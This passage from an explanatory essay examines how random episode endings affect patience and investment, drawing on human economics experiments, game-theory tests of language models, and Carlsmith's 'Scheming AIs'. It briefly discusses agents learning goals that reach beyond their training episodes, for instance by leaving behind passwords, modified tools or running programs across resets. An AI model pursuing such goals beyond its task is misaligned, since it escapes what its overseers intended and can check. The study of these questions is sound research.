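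If the asset has a 10% chance of vanishing each period, its expected total is ten dividends. Someone who cared only about the average and thought the chance was 25% would pay up to four dividends. Paying 40% of the expected value is thus equivalent to treating the ending as two and a half times as likely as it is. A miner that made the same mistake with a 5% chance of ending would act as if the chance were 12.5%, so it would not make the pickaxe, which is worthwhile only when the chance is below 10.4%.

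Duffy and colleagues ran two more versions to find out what had lowered the price. In one, trading lasted a known number of periods, and participants learned only afterwards how many dividends the asset had paid. The total was as uncertain as before, but the price was close to the expected value. In the other, the length of trading was random too, with dividends still revealed at the end, and the price was again close to the expected value. The price fell only when participants received dividends one at a time and could lose the asset after each one.

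One possible explanation is that people apply a penalty for risk in every period. Each period, the owner receives a guaranteed dividend and a chance of keeping the asset. Someone who treats a 90% chance of keeping it as 80% in every period would value the asset at five dividends instead of ten. Duffy and colleagues found that distorted probabilities of this kind could account for prices in all three versions. Participants' measured attitudes to risk explained only part of the gap, since they implied a price of about 70% of the expected value.

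The finding is not universal. Duffy and colleagues list 11 earlier experiments with assets of uncertain life, and several found prices that were too high, though many of these had other features that could affect prices. Standard reinforcement learning is risk-neutral, so an agent trained under random endings should not share this bias. A language model might still have learned it from human writing before reinforcement learning began.

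### Cooperation as an investment

Most laboratory work on random endings uses the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, cooperation can be an investment, because a player gives up points now in the hope that the other will cooperate later.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used two versions of the game with 390 students. In the first, each player earns 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 100. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, a player who cooperates gives up 35 points in the current round and gains 30 in every later one. If each round has a 50% chance of being the last, players can expect one more round on average, so cooperating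 loses more than it gains. In the second version, the loss is only 25 points and the gain is still 30, so cooperation is worthwhile.

Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. When the game was certain to end after one round, mutual cooperation was rare in both versions, and slightly rarer in the second. The result supports the payback calculation, because a small change in cost across the threshold made a large difference to cooperation. Most pairs still failed to cooperate even where it was worthwhile, since cooperation pays only if the partner cooperates too.

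Dal Bó also compared random endings with fixed limits of the same average length. When games averaged four rounds, 46% of players cooperated in the first round under the random ending and 35% under the fixed limit. By the fourth round, the rates were 35% and 11%. Only players with a fixed limit know which round is the last. Cooperating in that round cannot bring them any later benefit, which weakens the case for cooperating in the rounds before it.

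Overestimating the length of the game doesn't explain the difference. In a separate experiment, Dal Bó asked people to estimate the length of a randomly ending game, and 93% gave the correct average length or a lower one. Replacing a fixed limit with a random ending of the same mean length can thus encourage people to give up something now for a later benefit, as it does for an agent whose tool produces a steady income.

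Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, found a similar pattern in groups of four. Each participant received five tokens per round, which they could keep or contribute to the group. One set of groups played six rounds, and another had a one-in-six chance of stopping after each round. Contributions were similar at first. In the sixth round, the average contribution was 2.2 tokens under the random ending and 1.1 under the fixed limit.

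Contributions under the random ending also dipped in the fifth round and then recovered. Anderson and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected about six rounds and acted as if the end were near. A discounter facing a constant chance of ending would not do this. But only six groups were still playing by then, so the dip may be due to chance.

Other results are mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Normann and Wallace in which the type of ending did not significantly affect cooperation. They also cite a survey in which Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that random endings generally increase cooperation and that the effect grows with experience.

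### Language models told the chance of ending

Researchers have repeated these games with language models, telling them in the prompt how likely the game is to end after each round. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against ten simple programmed strategies. In their version, a player who cooperates with a partner who never forgives gives up 2 points now and gains 2 in every later round. The player can expect about nine more rounds if the chance of ending is 10%, three if it is 25%, and only a third of a round if it is 75%. A discounter facing this partner should therefore cooperate at 10% and 25% but not at 75%.

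Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to behaving like a discounter. It cooperated in 85% of moves when the chance of ending was 10%, 77% when it was 25%, and 2% when it was 75%. GPT-4o mini instead cooperated most when the chance of ending was highest, with rates of 88%, 87% and 96%. After successfully exploiting an opponent, it returned to cooperation 33% of the time when the chance of ending was 10% and 56% when it was 25%.

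The models also wrote a short reason for each move. In a sample of these, about 95% of Gemini's reasons and about 76% of those from OpenAI's models mentioned the length of the game. In one, an OpenAI model acknowledged the 75% chance that the game would end, but chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game continued. It evidently gave the probability little weight.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and successful strategies multiplied between phases, so the models did not face the same opponents throughout. In the 75% tournament, Gemini's copies spread while OpenAI's died out, leaving fewer than 200 OpenAI moves to analyse. Both models were small and are now several generations old.

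In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) came closer to the human experiments by giving six models the first version of Dal Bó's game, where cooperation is worthwhile at a 25% chance of ending but not at 50%. The table compares how often people and models cooperated, using Dal Bó's results for people with the same payoffs and simple averages for the models.

| Stated chance of ending after each round | People | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | Four other models |
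|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 81% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 83% | 20% |
| 25% | 36% | 82% | 14% |

People cooperated twice as much once cooperation became worthwhile. The Claude models cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the probability. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek, cooperated less at 25% than at 50%.

Wording mattered more than probability for the two Claude models. A game with a 0% chance of continuing is the same as a one-round game, yet these models cooperated 81% of the time when the prompt described a 0% chance of continuing and 31% when it described a one-round game. The other four models cooperated about 9% of the time in both cases. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models react to language about the future even when no more rounds will follow. Their prompt also told each model that it was an undergraduate in a research project, so some answers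 may have been role-play.

Newer models can be more sensitive to a known ending. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games, all with announced lengths. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Because behavior changes this much between generations, a current model may not respond to a random ending as its predecessors did.

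Cooperation is also only indirect evidence of willingness to invest. A model may cooperate because it expects the favour to be returned, because it values fairness, or because it has learned to sound agreeable. Only the first reason has much to do with the chance of another round. GPT-4o mini's 96% cooperation rate under a 75% chance of ending could reflect generosity rather than patience, and a generous model might still not spend ten steps on a pickaxe. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the miner's choice without a partner and varying the stated chance of ending. This would measure how the model responds to a stated probability, but it wouldn't show what the model learns when random endings interrupt its training.

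### What counts as an episode?

Whether learned impatience lasts depends partly on how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer finds natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training directly penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions.

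The two can differ when something survives the reset between intuitive episodes. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is an episode, a simple policy gradient method learns to take the point. But Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm was supposed to ignore rewards from later days.

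A random ending has the same weakness, because it discourages a slow investment only if it destroys the investment or keeps its benefits from affecting training. If a miner's pickaxe remained in the mine after the reset, the next episode's miner could use it at once. A coding agent might leave behind a password, a modified tool or a running program. If training rewarded behaviour across resets, an agent whose episodes averaged 20 steps could learn to make investments that took hundreds of steps.

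Episodes with a geometric ending also have no maximum length unless the developer sets one. With a 5% chance of ending at each step, one episode in a million lasts more than about 270 steps. Rewards at step 270 therefore have some influence on the objective, though almost none on what the agent learns. Carlsmith points out that the training run sets an outer limit, because no update can depend on events after training finishes.

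Experiments with people have a similar limitation. Jiang and colleagues quote an objection by Reinhard Selten and co-authors that a laboratory game can't continue "beyond the maximum time available", so participants know that its ending is not truly geometric. If participants in the money experiment had reasoned backwards from the end of the session, they should have refused tokens. They accepted them, so the distant time limit apparently had little effect on their choices.

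### Would an agent stay impatient after training?

Some alignment researchers expect agents to extend their discounting past the episode boundary. During training, the boundary is artificial and the discount factor applies only within it. An agent that later works in the real world, where its actions have effects long after a task ends, might keep discounting at the same rate from one task to the next. It would then care about what happens after the episode, but not much about the distant future.

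The opposing argument is that training gives an agent no reason to care about what happens after the episode. If an agent gives up reward within the episode for something later, training penalises it, and the parts of the model that control how far ahead it looks should adjust until it stops making that trade. Carlsmith notes that this argument applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes.

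The argument has a gap, because training penalises long-term goals only when they reduce reward. Carlsmith imagines an agent trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes. It could learn to want as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, they receive the same reward, and which one the agent learns depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the model to represent. Carlsmith also suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because they give the agent more practice in reasoning about distant consequences. Short random episodes would give the agent less of this practice.

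Random endings and explicit discounting may also lead to different behaviour after training, even if they favour the same policy during it. An agent that adopts an explicitly discounted objective as its goal will be impatient in any environment. An agent trained with random endings and no discount has reason to hurry only because the episode may stop, so if it understands this, it has no reason to hurry once episodes no longer end at random.

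An agent could even infer that the random endings had stopped from how long a task had run. Suppose it starts a real task 90% sure that the 5% chance of ending at each step still applies, and 10% sure that there are no random endings. If the task is still running after 43 steps, the two possibilities are about equally likely. After 100 steps, the agent should be about 95% sure that the random endings have stopped. Its impatience would therefore fade in long tasks, where slow acquisitions are most useful. Telling the agent that it has no deadline could have the same effect immediately, particularly if it had learned to adapt to announced limits, as BudgetMix agents do.

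An agent may also learn simpler habits, such as taking the shortest route or not looking for tools, without representing the chance that the episode will end. These habits could survive a change in how episodes end because they never depended on a calculation. Zheng and colleagues found that most of their models responded weakly to stated probabilities, which makes this seem plausible, although those models had not trained under random endings.

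Human behaviour offers a rough comparison. Dal Bó suggests that people bring habits from everyday life, where relationships rarely have a known end, into games that have one. The habit carried over to one-round games but faded with experience. Cooperation fell from 27% of players in their first match to 7% in their tenth, with a new partner each time. A deployed model whose weights no longer change can't learn from experience in quite the same way, though it may adapt within a long task.

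Developers can also weaken the effect by how they reward long-term work. A company that wants an agent to increase next year's profit can't wait a year to score each attempt. Carlsmith describes an alternative in which the company rewards short-term actions that an evaluator thinks will lead to the long-term result. If the agent gets this reward at step five for groundwork that will pay off next year, a random ending discounts the reward for five steps of delay instead of a year. The agent could then learn to pursue distant goals even though its training episodes were short.

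### Agents that decide for themselves when to stop

Agents with no stated limit provide some evidence that models have characteristic working lengths. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that play games, including StarCraft II and Civilization. The agents had no budget or deadline and decided for themselves when they had finished.

Agents that saw good evidence that their program had solved the game usually stopped after some final polishing. When agents never saw such evidence, how much text they read before stopping depended mainly on the model. The typical amount ranged from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median varied by no more than 15% between games.

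These amounts do not necessarily reflect time horizons left over from training, because a constant discount factor does not imply a characteristic stopping point. A discounter continues if the expected improvement is worth the delay, which depends on how much improvement remains, not on how much text the agent has already read. A discount would affect the choice between a quick method and a slow one that works better, but the experiment did not vary that choice.

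The stopping times look more like a soft limit than an imitation of geometric endings. Sessions with the same model and game typically differed by a factor of two or three. If an agent had a constant chance of stopping at each token, the longest of six sessions would be less than three times as long as the shortest only about 2% of the time.

Huang and Xiao present the amounts as predictions of when an agent will stop and do not claim to have identified an internal mechanism. Each model ran inside its own developer's software, which manages how much earlier text the model receives, and they could not rule out that this caused some of the differences between developers. The amounts were not firm limits, and some of GPT-5.6-sol's Civilization sessions ran to as much as 16 times its typical amount. One lasted about 190 hours before something outside the agent stopped it, and the resulting program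 lost all 16 of its test games.

The strongest model in the experiment, GPT-6 Astra, had no measurable limit of this kind. It ended 14 sessions itself, each after receiving evidence that its program worked. It may have a limit that it never reached, or it may stop only when the evidence is good enough.

To find out whether random endings have a lasting effect on how far ahead a model plans, researchers would have to train copies of it with different chances of an episode ending, then give every copy the same tasks with no random ending. If the copies trained with frequent endings still avoided slow but worthwhile tools after hundreds of uninterrupted steps, that would be good evidence that the habit lasts.
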